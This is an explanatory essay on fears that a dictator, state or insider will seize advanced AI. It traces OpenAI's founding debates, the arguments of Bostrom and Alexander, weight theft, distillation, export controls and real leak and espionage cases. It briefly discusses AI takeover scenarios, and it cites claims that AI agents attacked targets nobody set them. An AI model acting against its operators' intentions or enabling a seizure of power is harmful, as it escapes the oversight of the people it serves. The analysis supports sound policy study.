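# The fear that a dictator, a government or an intelligence agency will take control of advanced AI

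## What the warning says and what it assumes

Since the mid-2010s, company founders, officials and researchers have warned in debates on AI policy that a dictator, a government or an intelligence agency could take control of advanced AI, and they have used the warning to support very different proposals. Elon Musk gave an early version in September 2016, in an interview titled *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future*. Sam Altman, with whom he had recently co-founded the research lab OpenAI, asked him what a good future with AI would look like. Musk answered that no single company or small group should control advanced AI, partly because they could lose it to "some evil dictator", or "a country could send their intelligence agency to go steal it". He proposed making the technology widely available.

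He called his view "not prescriptive" but "hopefully predictive", and said that it was the best alternative he could come up with and that someone else might improve on it. But later in the same answer he was prescriptive, saying that "we must have democratization of AI technology".

Musk also worried more about the people who control AI than about AI itself. The interview transcript is garbled where he says this, but *Watch Elon Musk Divulge His Biggest Fear About Artificial Intelligence* (Hackett, 2016) quotes a clearer version from a film clip a month earlier. In the clip, Musk said the biggest risk was that AI would follow the will of the people who set its goals, rather than develop "a will of its own". He gave the example of a hedge fund that, intending no harm, tells an AI to maximize its portfolio, and the AI shorts consumer stocks, buys defense stocks and starts a war. In the interview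 with Altman, he added that even if an AI's owner would never misuse it, somebody worse could take it, which implies that a trustworthy developer is not enough.

### The four parts of the warning

Any warning of this kind has four parts: who the speaker fears will take control, how they would gain control, what they would do with it, and what policy the speaker thinks should follow. Each part can vary independently of the others.

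Musk's 2016 answer was about foreign rulers and their spies. Other speakers have worried about the leaders of AI labs, about companies, and about the United States. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of OpenAI's other founders, wrote to Musk that the lab's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", AGI being artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people at most kinds of mental work (*openai email archives*). They shared Musk's worry that Demis Hassabis, the head of the rival lab DeepMind, could create such a dictatorship, but told Musk it would be a bad idea to build a structure in which he could become a dictator himself. By September 2026, Altman was naming too much power in the hands of one person or company as one of AI's two major risks, according to Kumari (2026) in *AI slow down*. The United States can also worry its own allies. At the G7 summit in June 2026,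 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned of an America that could "turn off the switch" on AI that other economies depend on, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

There are four ways to gain control of advanced AI. Musk warned about one of them, the theft or copying of a model that somebody else has built. A state can also develop its own. An article in War on the Rocks (2025) treated both as plausible for China, which might reach advanced AI "more or less on its own" or through espionage and sabotage.

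The third route is legal or physical compulsion of a developer. A government doesn't need to steal from a company it can command, and a case from June 2026 shows how quickly a command can work. The US Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, requiring a license before any foreign person anywhere could use its new Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not screen out foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone, as the law firm Mayer Brown recounted in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. The government stopped others from using the models but acquired nothing itself. That is a lesser power than using the models, though both powers would draw on some of the same authority over the company.

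The fourth route is capture by insiders, in which a founder, an executive or a faction with legitimate access uses the model for private ends without taking it out of the company. An employee who carries a copy out for a foreign intelligence service is committing theft, which belongs under the first route. Brockman and Sutskever were worried about capture. Securing the data center does not prevent it, because the insiders already have authorized access.

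People who give this warning usually mean that the controller could do one of three things, though they often treat them as one. The controller might use AI to win wars, or at least to gain so large a military edge that no one dares to fight. A ruler might use it to watch and repress a population while depending on fewer human helpers. Or a regime might use it to become permanent, so that nobody inside or outside could overturn it, which writers on the subject call lock-in. The War on the Rocks article, for instance, moved in a sentence from military and economic superiority to "a strategic monopoly on global power". Evidence that AI would give a military advantage is little support for the much larger claim that it would make a regime permanent.

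### One fear, several policies

The first three parts do not settle the fourth. In 2024, for example, Mark Zuckerberg and Leopold Aschenbrenner both started from Chinese espionage against American labs and drew opposite conclusions. Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, wanted companies to publish their models. He argued that America's adversaries "are great at espionage" and would get hold of closed models anyway, so keeping models closed would mostly hurt allies and smaller organizations. Slashdot's *Open Source AI Better for US as China Will Steal Tech Anyway* quotes the passage. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wanted models guarded like nuclear secrets. Situational Awareness' *lock down the labs*, a chapter of his essay on the coming of AGI, proposes data centers with no connection to outside networks, staff with security clearances, and the government's help throughout.

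The same fear appears in arguments about how fast to develop AI. President Donald Trump's whole argument for rejecting calls to slow down in September 2026 was that America must stay ahead of China, and Kumari quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace the same month. His reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) are that AI is speeding up its own development and that AI agents have attacked targets nobody set them. He gives the danger of leaving AI "in the hands of authoritarian powers" as a reason not to stop, so it limits how far his proposal goes.

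Fear of one's own government suggests yet another response. After the June order, Anthropic accepted that the state should be able to block unsafe models but asked that it do so through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in statute, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*.

These people differ mostly over questions that the warning leaves open and that anyone who accepts it still has to answer. Zuckerberg and Aschenbrenner disagree about whether secrecy can work against a determined state. Musk in 2016 and Aschenbrenner in 2024 disagree about whether a few well-guarded holders are safer than many unguarded ones.

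### What there is to take

An AI model starts as a program containing billions of adjustable numbers. In training, the developer's computers feed it text, images or tasks, measure how far its output is from the target, and adjust the numbers to reduce the error, repeating this an enormous number of times. The final numbers, called weights, hold whatever the model has learned, from the way words go together to facts and habits of reasoning, as AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* explains. The weights are stored as a file. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its file takes up 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), which fits on a portable drive. The file does not include the recipe, which is the data, code and methods used to produce it. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought the recipe was more urgent to protect than the weights.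 A spy who learned it could help a rival build the next model as well as the current one.

Compute means the chips and running time needed to train or run a model. Training a leading model takes far more compute than any single use, but running one at full size still takes a lot. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, lists a set-up of 64 or more specialized AI chips for Kimi K3. The developers of one common program for running models ask for at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Most people who download Kimi K3 cannot run it. Smaller models need less. Meta designed its Muse Glimmer for a personal computer with one graphics card, Reuters reported in August 2026. Compute also limits how many copies of a model can work at once, which matters a lot to a government that wants to read everyone's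 mail.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access over the internet, so it can see requests, refuse some of them and cut a customer off. Once the weights are public, nobody can do any of this. Anyone who has the weights can also retrain the model, and according to AI Central, adapting one to a special task takes hours on a single high-end chip. Safeguards built into the model therefore give little protection against such a person. Open-weight models are usually less open than open-source ones, though, because most of their developers keep the training data and code private.

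A developer can copy part of a closed model's ability without access to its weights. In distillation, the developer puts many questions to a strong "teacher" model, collects the answers, and trains a "student" model to respond in the same way. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, describes it as a cheap way to transfer skills with "minimal performance loss". Companies routinely distill their own models. The dispute is over outsiders who distill a competitor's model without permission. In September 2026, American security agencies accused Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. A student learns only from what the teacher's answers reveal, so distillation copies less than stealing the weights would, but it doesn't require breaking into the developer's systems.

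Export controls are laws under which a government forbids or licenses the transfer of goods, software or know-how to foreigners. They suit chips fairly well because chips are objects that cross borders, although buyers can still reach them through third countries. The Commerce Department issued a rule on November 16, 2026 to address that gap. According to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, the rule restricts sales to data centers in countries under American arms embargoes, including China, and requires new licenses for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

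These laws are hard to apply to AI models. A closed model can stay on a server in the United States while people in a hundred countries use it, and Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, asks what counts as an export in that case. The Commerce Department said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export, but its letter to Anthropic assumed that it was.

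### Why a model is unlike a stolen weapon

Someone who steals a model's weights only copies them, so the owner still has the model and may never notice the theft. Aschenbrenner compares this to the Nazis getting an exact duplicate of every atomic bomb made at Los Alamos, which would still have had its own bombs. Theft can therefore end a monopoly on AI but cannot by itself create one. To dominate the original owner, the thief must still pull ahead, with more chips or less caution. Aschenbrenner thinks China might manage both. He argues that it could build more data centers than the United States and would skip safety work that an American project would want to do.

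Compulsion and insider capture do not have this difficulty, because a government or founder who controls the only copy of the best model starts with the monopoly. A ruler who wants to repress his own citizens does not need to be ahead of other states, since those citizens have no comparable system to counter his. An older model would be enough, perhaps one he had downloaded legally.

A dictator who stole a model's weights would still need chips to run it, which is the argument for controlling chips even if weights leak. That argument is weaker than it used to be. According to AI Central, the Chinese company Zhipu AI trained GLM-5, a model with 744 billion parameters, entirely on Huawei chips, so at least one developer has built a competitive model without Nvidia hardware.

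Stolen models also lose their advantage quickly. Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that the best open-weight models reached a given level about four months after the best closed ones, Tom's Hardware reported. The researcher Sebastian Raschka put the gap at 93 days as of December 3, according to a Japanese summary on HeadTopics. If anyone can download a near-equal within a few months, a spy agency that steals today's leading model gains only a few months' advantage. Aschenbrenner conceded that a stolen GPT-4, OpenAI's best-known model at the time, would not have done much for China.

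In 2024, Aschenbrenner forecast that AI models would become able to do AI research themselves, with each generation helping to build a better one faster. He feared that a rival who stole such a model could start the same process at once, erasing any lead the owner had, and that a few months might then decide the outcome. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that AI's growing ability to build its successors had been the main cause of much faster progress since the summer.

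Even so, faster progress does not necessarily lead to world domination. In *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Stefan Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, challenges Amodei to explain how a marginal lead in models would become military supremacy when factories, energy, minerals, alliances and logistics also decide wars. He doubts that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make those factors irrelevant. This is a good objection to any version of the warning in which stealing a model file leads directly to ruling the world. It is much weaker against the fear that a government will use AI on its own people, because the ruler already controls the factories and the police.

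## 2015 to 2019: from spreading AI to holding it back

Altman first proposed the lab that became OpenAI as a way to beat Google. On May 25, 2015, while running the start-up investor Y Combinator, he wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI. He thought "the answer is almost definitely not", so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He had in mind a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. The message is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of emails made public through Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's own posts.

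Google already owned DeepMind, Hassabis's lab, and Musk brings it up in these letters far more often than any government. In February 2016 he told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* calls Hassabis a huge theme of the court documents as a whole. But in the unredacted parts of the collected letters, nobody gives evidence that Hassabis wanted to rule anything. Nando de Freitas, a researcher who reported to Hassabis at the time, called most of what the letters say about DeepMind "absolute rubbish", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI is "beyond any HBO show"* (2024). He complained that DeepMind had opened its labs to the people who then accused it.

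In June 2015 Altman sketched how the new lab would work. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". He described the aim as "individual empowerment", but where it wasn't obvious what the good of the world meant, five men would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, and the technology billionaires Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied, "Agree on all". Altman also expected an "ongoing conversation" about which work to publish. In November he proposed bylaws that would forbid researchers to release any technology that might endanger humanity unless the board agreed.

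So the founders never planned to give everything away, but their public language was looser than the plan. Three days before the launch, Musk drafted an opening paragraph saying the company's philosophy was "to disseminate AI technology as broadly as possible". Altman rewrote it an hour later, keeping almost the same words, and said that AI should "not be concentrated in the hands of the few".

### The founding argument

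On December 11, 2015, the day OpenAI launched, the journalist Steven Levy published an interview with Musk and Altman in Backchannel. Musk said there were two schools of thought, one favoring many AIs and the other a small number, and added, "We think probably many is good." Altman promised that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. Levy then asked, "If I'm Dr. Evil and I use it, won't you be empowering me?" Musk said they had debated this quite a bit. Altman answered that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would probably stop "the occasional bad actors" in the same way. He thought a single AI vastly stronger than anything else would be worse, because nothing could counteract it if Dr. Evil got hold of it. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) reproduces the exchange. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications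 of Openness in AI Development* (2016) quotes another passage from the interview, in which Musk said the best defense against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI".

This argument has two premises. The first, which Altman stated directly, is that power held by many people checks power held by one. The second is that what everyone has is not worth stealing. If OpenAI publishes its work, a spy who breaks in gets no lead over anybody. Nobody put it that way in 2015, when the founders were mainly worried about Google, but this premise connects theft with openness in Musk's 2016 interview with Altman.

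Publishing AI takes away a thief's exclusive advantage, but a dictator can still download it. His subjects can too, but that helps them only if they can do as much with it as he can. Unless they can keep him in check, preventing a thief from having exclusive access achieves little. Brockman recognized this condition in March 2016, when he wrote in draft answers for a fact-checker at Wired that "many agents with about the same capabilities" could keep any one bad actor in check. He added that OpenAI did not claim to have all the answers. Equal access to software gives people equal capabilities only if they also have similar amounts of compute, and a government usually has far more than its citizens.

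### Alexander's objection

Six days after the launch, the blogger Scott Alexander published *Should AI Be Open?* on Slate Star Codex. He imagined a group of people around 1920 who fear that one nation will monopolize the atomic bomb, since uranium is scarce. Their physicists discover a bomb that anyone can build from car parts, but a small mistake in assembly blows up the hemisphere. The group mails instructions to every household. This ends the danger of a monopoly, but within a week assembly mistakes destroy both hemispheres.

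Alexander thought the founders were wrong to focus on Dr. Evil. He described a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI for years before he trusts it, and Dr. Amoral, who doesn't. Dr. Amoral is faster, so Dr. Good can win only with a head start, which he might get if the best researchers join him. He would lose that head start by publishing what he knows, so openness would let "the most careless person in the world determine the speed of AI research".

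The objection depends on two assumptions that Alexander spelled out: that AI might go from animal intelligence to far above human intelligence in weeks, which he and others call a hard takeoff, and that people would find so strong an AI hard to control. A hard takeoff would leave almost no time in which everybody had a useful AI of their own, and if people couldn't control the AI, nobody, good or evil, would be using it. He joked that if Dr. Evil did command a superintelligence, people should "cry tears of joy", since somebody would have solved the control problem. He granted that if AI improved slowly and stayed easy to steer, people would have to worry about who controlled it, and that OpenAI's approach would make the most sense in that case.

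Development since 2015 has looked more like the slow case, with several companies near the same level at any one time. This partly supports the founders' view, though less so now that AI does a growing share of the work of developing its successors.

Alexander also asked what the founders were afraid of. One possibility was that a company might dominate AI as Microsoft had dominated desktop software, but he noted that Apple and Google had since overtaken Microsoft. Another was that an AI owner might become strong enough to challenge the state. He argued that the government would step in once someone was perhaps a quarter as powerful as itself, unless the AI grew too fast for anyone to react. And if AI could grow that fast and still obey its owner, he wrote, "we shouldn't be giving him all our research".

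This is a good answer to the fear of Google, but not to the fear of a dictator, because it relies on a lawful government to intervene and a dictator has no such government above him. Slate Star Codex's closest example of a state as the sole holder is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, which is only one case and involves a democracy. Alexander wrote that the United States mostly failed to press its advantage and let the Russians steal the plans, and that things turned out "pretty okay".

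Some computer scientists defended openness. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2016) replied to Alexander that the public should turn against secret, large-scale AI projects, and answered the takeoff argument by pointing to the scale of computing that the first human-level AI would need. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) found that people working on AI safety were divided, and wrote that many of them were "justifiably afraid" of concentrating the power to create AGI and choose its values.

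### Sutskever's reply

On January 2, 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the court papers sent Musk the essay and asked for his counter-arguments. Musk forwarded it to his co-founders, and Sutskever answered within the hour. He didn't dispute the reasoning. If a hard takeoff came and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, he wrote, publishing everything would help "someone unscrupulous with access to overwhelming amount of hardware". He expected the lab to publish less as its work advanced. In his reading, the company's name promised everyone a share of the benefits once AI existed, and it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing was right in the short and possibly medium term, for recruitment. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

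OpenAI published this letter in 2024 to defend itself after Musk sued it for becoming what his complaint called a closed-source subsidiary of Microsoft, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024). The letter is strong evidence that OpenAI's later secrecy did not betray what the founders had privately agreed. It also shows that little was left of the founding argument three weeks after the launch. A lab that keeps an AI to itself still holds the power, even if it shares the wealth. Nothing then checks the lab, and the AI is again worth stealing. Yet in September 2016 Musk was still saying in public that the technology must be widely available. He may have meant the benefits, as Sutskever did, but listeners could not have known that.

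### What Bostrom added

Bostrom examined the question most carefully, in a paper that appeared as a report in 2016 and that the journal Global Policy accepted for 2017. He objected to treating openness as a single choice. A lab can be open about its science and source code, data, safety methods, capabilities, or goals and governance, and each kind of openness has different effects.

Bostrom favored almost all forms of openness in AI development for the near term. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so publishing lets more people use existing methods. He noted that AI could help oppressive regimes find dissidents, but thought the wider benefits were probably larger. Over a few more years, the effect of a general rule for openness is harder to predict, because companies may invest less in new ideas if they can't keep them to themselves.

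The long term worried him more. He separated the control problem, which is how to build an AI that does what its designers intend, from the political problem, which is how to get the people who hold it to use it for the common good. If everyone has the same algorithms, more developers will be close to the lead in the final stages of development, and the leader can't pause without risking being overtaken. Suppose a safety mechanism takes six months to add once the rest of the AI works, or makes the AI run a hundred times slower. A developer with a long lead can accept that, but one with rivals a few weeks behind would lose its lead to a rival that skips the mechanism. The more rivals there are, the more likely it is that one of them will skip it.

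Bostrom accepted Musk's main point about the political problem, which was that openness makes a small group less likely to take control of the future. He then asked who would gain instead, and found two opposing effects.

The first comes from hardware. When everyone has the same code, developers differ in their compute and data. Money buys compute, and governments can control it to some degree, so influence over advanced AI would roughly follow the wealth and power that countries and people already have. A rich dictatorship that downloads free code would get a share of that influence in proportion to its chips, which should worry anyone afraid of "some evil dictator".

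The other effect comes from ideas, and Bostrom illustrates it with a small model. An AI requires *k* separate ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of *r* per year. A lone researcher who works for *y* years finds each idea with probability p = 1 − e^(−ry), and all of them with probability p^k. A group of *n* who share their results finds each idea with probability q = 1 − e^(−rny), and all of them with probability q^k. The group is therefore (q/p)^k times as likely to succeed. If ry = 0.1 and the group has ten members, the lone researcher has about a 10% chance of finding each idea and the group about 63%. The group is then 6.6 times as likely to succeed if one idea is missing, which is less than its advantage in numbers, and about 290 times as likely if three are missing. Secrecy therefore favors big companies and national projects, because each developer has to find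 many ideas alone, while openness gives a small team a real chance by leaving perhaps one idea to find.

Bostrom concluded that the effect of openness on existing powers was ambiguous and would depend on whether hardware or ideas were the bottleneck. By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's founders expected the bottleneck to be hardware.

He was also skeptical that many AIs would restrain each other. Competition among humans, he pointed out, did little to protect the other hominid species. And if developers all start from the same published code, their AIs may share the same flaw and fail together. He thought that without a state strong enough to police the AIs, people might be like the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, seeking safety by allying with whichever great power was winning.

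The paper also argues that openness about capabilities makes nationalization more likely, because a government can see when and where to step in. Sharing science and code has the opposite effect, because the knowledge is spread across many places and there is less to seize. By this reasoning, a lab that publishes impressive results but keeps its methods secret is the most exposed to a government takeover. OpenAI moved in that direction after 2018, as did most of its competitors.

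Bostrom considered the plan that Sutskever had described in private, to start open and close later. He saw its appeal. Early research would have spread anyway by the time it mattered, so publishing it had little downside. But openness that a lab can end whenever it likes "cannot serve as a credible commitment" to share advanced AI, and preventing a monopoly was a main reason to be open. The collected letters contain no reply by OpenAI's founders to this point.

 

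On balance, Bostrom judged that closer competition was bad for the political problem too, at least for someone who wants above all to avoid human extinction. He reasoned that many independent holders of advanced AI would make it harder to form what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single top-level decision-making body that can solve global coordination problems. He allowed that a singleton could serve many people's wishes or only a few people's, which leaves a large question open for anyone who fears a permanent dictatorship and wants to know beforehand which kind it will be.

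### Compute, China and a change of course

In June 2017 Sutskever explained to Musk why OpenAI needed more chips. A large cluster had once let a lab run more experiments, but not bigger ones, so a university could keep up with Google. Engineers had since learned to combine hundreds of processors to run a single experiment a hundred times larger. Sutskever estimated that the smallest competitive cluster had grown by a factor of 10 to 100. On July 12 he proposed going from 600 processors to 5,000, estimated that AGI would take less than $10 billion in hardware, and said the lab needed, among other things, to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". That goal was very different from the idea of many agents with about the same capabilities. OpenAI later said it had realized in 2017 that it would need billions of dollars for compute.

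The next day Brockman told Shivon Zilis, an adviser who acted as go-between, about a talk with Musk. Musk had said that the nonprofit structure was right early on but might not be any more, and Brockman and Sutskever agreed.

A week later, on July 20, the Chinese government published a national AI program, aiming to catch up with the leading countries by 2020 and become the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. Musk sent his co-founders a newspaper report on it. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote, adding that this was maybe "another reason to change course". Brockman agreed completely and laid out a path: a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company with its own hardware from 2018, and then a "Government project", with question marks for the date.

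In 2016 Musk had cited the danger of theft as a reason to spread the technology, and here he cited it as a reason to leave the nonprofit model. The plan may have strengthened his view, but it did not start the change. The order of the letters shows that the founders had begun to change course over the cost of compute before the plan came out, and Musk himself called China "another" reason.

### Who would control the lab

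Over the next two months the founders negotiated over a for-profit company, and they began to fear that one of them would control AGI. Zilis reported that Brockman and Sutskever had one non-negotiable demand, an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. Musk wanted more than half the equity. On September 13 he told them that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or perhaps 16 members, which would leave him with about a quarter of the influence.

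Brockman and Sutskever did not trust the promise. In their September 20 letter, where they wrote of an "AGI dictatorship", they told Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that he had said he did not want such control, but had also insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge. They also asked Altman why the same title mattered so much to him. Their objection to Musk was the same as Bostrom's to reversible openness: a person who can later choose to keep power has not committed to giving it up. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding the lab unless they committed to stay with it as a nonprofit.

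Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. A few weeks before, Andrej Karpathy, who led AI work at Musk's company Tesla, had written to him that OpenAI could not raise enough money to compete with Google. Karpathy added that if OpenAI kept publishing anyway, it "might in fact be making things worse", because Google could copy any advance at once and apply it at a larger scale. Musk passed this on to Brockman and Sutskever, saying Karpathy was "exactly right", and concluded that OpenAI should attach itself to Tesla.

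### What the trial added

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, and the case reached a jury in Oakland, California, in April 2026. He testified that he had wanted an open-source nonprofit to be "some sort of counterpoint" to Google (Gold, Delouya and Maruf, 2026, *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial*). His lawyers showed the jury a founding document from 2015 that mentioned "open source technology for the public benefit" (Mint, *Elon Musk vs Sam Altman Day 2*). OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told the jury that Musk himself had pushed for a for-profit company and left when he could not have full control of it.

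Musk also gave a motive that has little to do with dictators. He testified that he had asked Larry Page, Google's co-founder, what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this would be fine so long as AI survived, then called him a "speciesist". Musk told the jury this was the reason OpenAI exists, according to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned 'charity' mission*. The letters of 2015 are better evidence of the founders' motives than Musk's testimony eleven years later, when he owned a competing company. They confirm the rivalry with Google but don't mention this quarrel.

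The trial did not settle which account of the founding was right. On May 18, 2026, after less than two hours, the jury found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The limits were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. An antitrust question about how OpenAI and Microsoft had raised money was still open at that point, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026). The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only questions about timing, and Musk announced an appeal, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026).

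In July 2026 Musk conceded to the editor of The Economist that his attempt to stop one company from dominating AI may have done the opposite, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). Critics had predicted this. The essay *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argued that a credible competitor would make DeepMind more dangerous, whatever one thought of DeepMind before, and that published results would help others who cared less about safety join the race.

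### Putin's remark and Musk's warnings

On September 1, 2017, Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever became the leader in AI would rule the world. He also said that it would be undesirable for anyone to gain a monopoly and that Russia would share its knowledge with other countries, but people who repeat the remark usually leave this out. His full remarks were close to what Musk and Altman had told Levy, though few people believed the offer to share when it came from Putin.

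On September 4 Musk responded on Twitter that competition between countries for superiority in AI was the most likely cause of a third world war, and that governments would take AI from companies at gunpoint if necessary. A year earlier he had described theft rather than compulsion. Government involvement was not a new idea to him, since Brockman had included a government project in OpenAI's plans six weeks before. That evening Brockman told Zilis that Musk would hardly negotiate on his demand for 50 to 60 percent of the company's equity.

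There is little sign that Putin changed anyone's plans at OpenAI. Nobody mentions him in the collected letters, and the decisions about compute and company structure were already under way. His sentence was useful mainly to people who needed a short way to say that AI was a contest between states. Trump said much the same thing in 2026 with "whoever wins AI wins."

Musk supplied another lasting phrase in April 2018, in the documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?*. He said that a company or small group with a godlike AI could take over the world, and that a human dictator eventually dies, while an AI would live forever as an immortal dictator. His warning shifts from people who control an AI to an AI that controls people. Guarding a model against spies would address only the first danger. The phrase made the fear of permanent rule easy to remember but did not explain how such rule would work.

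### The Charter and GPT-2

OpenAI put its change of policy in writing the same month. In a draft of its Charter that Altman sent Musk on April 2, 2018, a week before publication, the company promised to spread the benefits of AGI and to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". It still published most of its research, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing". Musk, who had left the board by then, replied, "Sounds fine". The Charter made public a position that Sutskever had taken privately in January 2016.

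The Charter also departed from the founding argument by committing OpenAI to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously and came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Altman and Musk had wanted many AIs in 2015 because they thought a single strong one was dangerous. By 2018 the company was prepared to help create a single leader, because it had come to think a race at the end would be worse. Brockman had told Musk in January that it "doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". Alexander and Bostrom had made this argument earlier, and it is closer to the Charter's reasoning than anything Putin said.

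The first well-known test of the new policy was GPT-2, a text-writing model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI released a small version and a paper on how the model worked, but withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter model, the training data and the training code, citing the Charter's passage on publishing. It said it was worried about fake news articles, impersonation, spam and abuse on social media, all of which ordinary criminals and propagandists might attempt. It did not list a dictator seizing the model among its worries. Over the following months OpenAI released two larger versions, watched for abuse and consulted outside researchers. In November it published the full model and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

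A staged release gives people time to study a model before everyone has it, which was its purpose, but it offers almost no protection against a government. In August 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full model, two young computer scientists from Brown University built and published a copy of about the same size, using the paper and roughly $50,000 of cloud computing. Any intelligence agency could have done the same without stealing anything.

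## 2023 and 2024: how a state could steal a model, and how hard it is to stop

Two people rebuilt GPT-2 in 2019 for about $50,000, but by 2023 rebuilding a leading model cost far more. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American nonprofit research organization RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). A government could therefore save a great deal of money by stealing a model, and security specialists began to study this danger, which Musk had mentioned in passing in 2016.

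Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published a Preparedness Framework that December. Both companies promised to protect models according to how dangerous they were. RAND noted that such policies did not yet specify concrete protections, and it tried to do so in its report.

### Leaks and thefts on record

In early 2023, Meta offered its language model LLaMA to approved researchers, government officials and members of civil society. Within weeks, a user of the message board 4chan posted a file that let anyone download it. It was the first time a major company's proprietary model had leaked to the public, according to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. Meta could not recall the copies, and it said it would keep sharing its research, as Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (2023) reported.

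The LLaMA leak shows that one careless or disloyal holder is enough to release a model permanently. It is poor evidence about espionage, because Meta had already given copies to many outsiders, so nobody needed to break into its servers. A state that wanted the model could probably have found a friendly academic to apply for it. RAND counts one more arguable case, from January 2024, when the head of the French company Mistral confirmed the leak of a model that came close to GPT-4 in performance.

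In 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of how it designed its AI, but did not reach the systems where it builds and keeps its models. Executives told the staff in April 2023 and also told the board, but decided not to tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. The New York Times first reported the breach in July 2024, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024).

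Verdict's *Hacker stole OpenAI’s internal AI details in 2023* reported that executives believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. Newser's *OpenAI kept mum after hacker stole its secrets* reported that they did not inform federal law enforcement, so the public has only OpenAI's word for who did it. Some employees worried that China could do the same. The intrusion is a better warning about the theft of know-how than of weights, since engineers discuss their methods in places that are much easier to enter than the machines holding the model. It also shows that a lab can keep a theft quiet for more than a year.

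The best-documented thief of AI technology is Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account. The pages described Google's custom AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The department does not mention model weights in its account of what he took.

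During the same months, Ding was negotiating to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, then founded his own. One of its documents contained the claim that "we just need to replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. Prosecutors said that while he was in China promoting the company, an intern used his Google badge to make it look as if he were at the office. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* gives both details.

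A jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on January 29, 2026, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The FBI called it the first conviction on AI-related espionage charges. On August 20, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Ding had applied to a government talent program in Shanghai, but only in late 2023, months after the copying ended.

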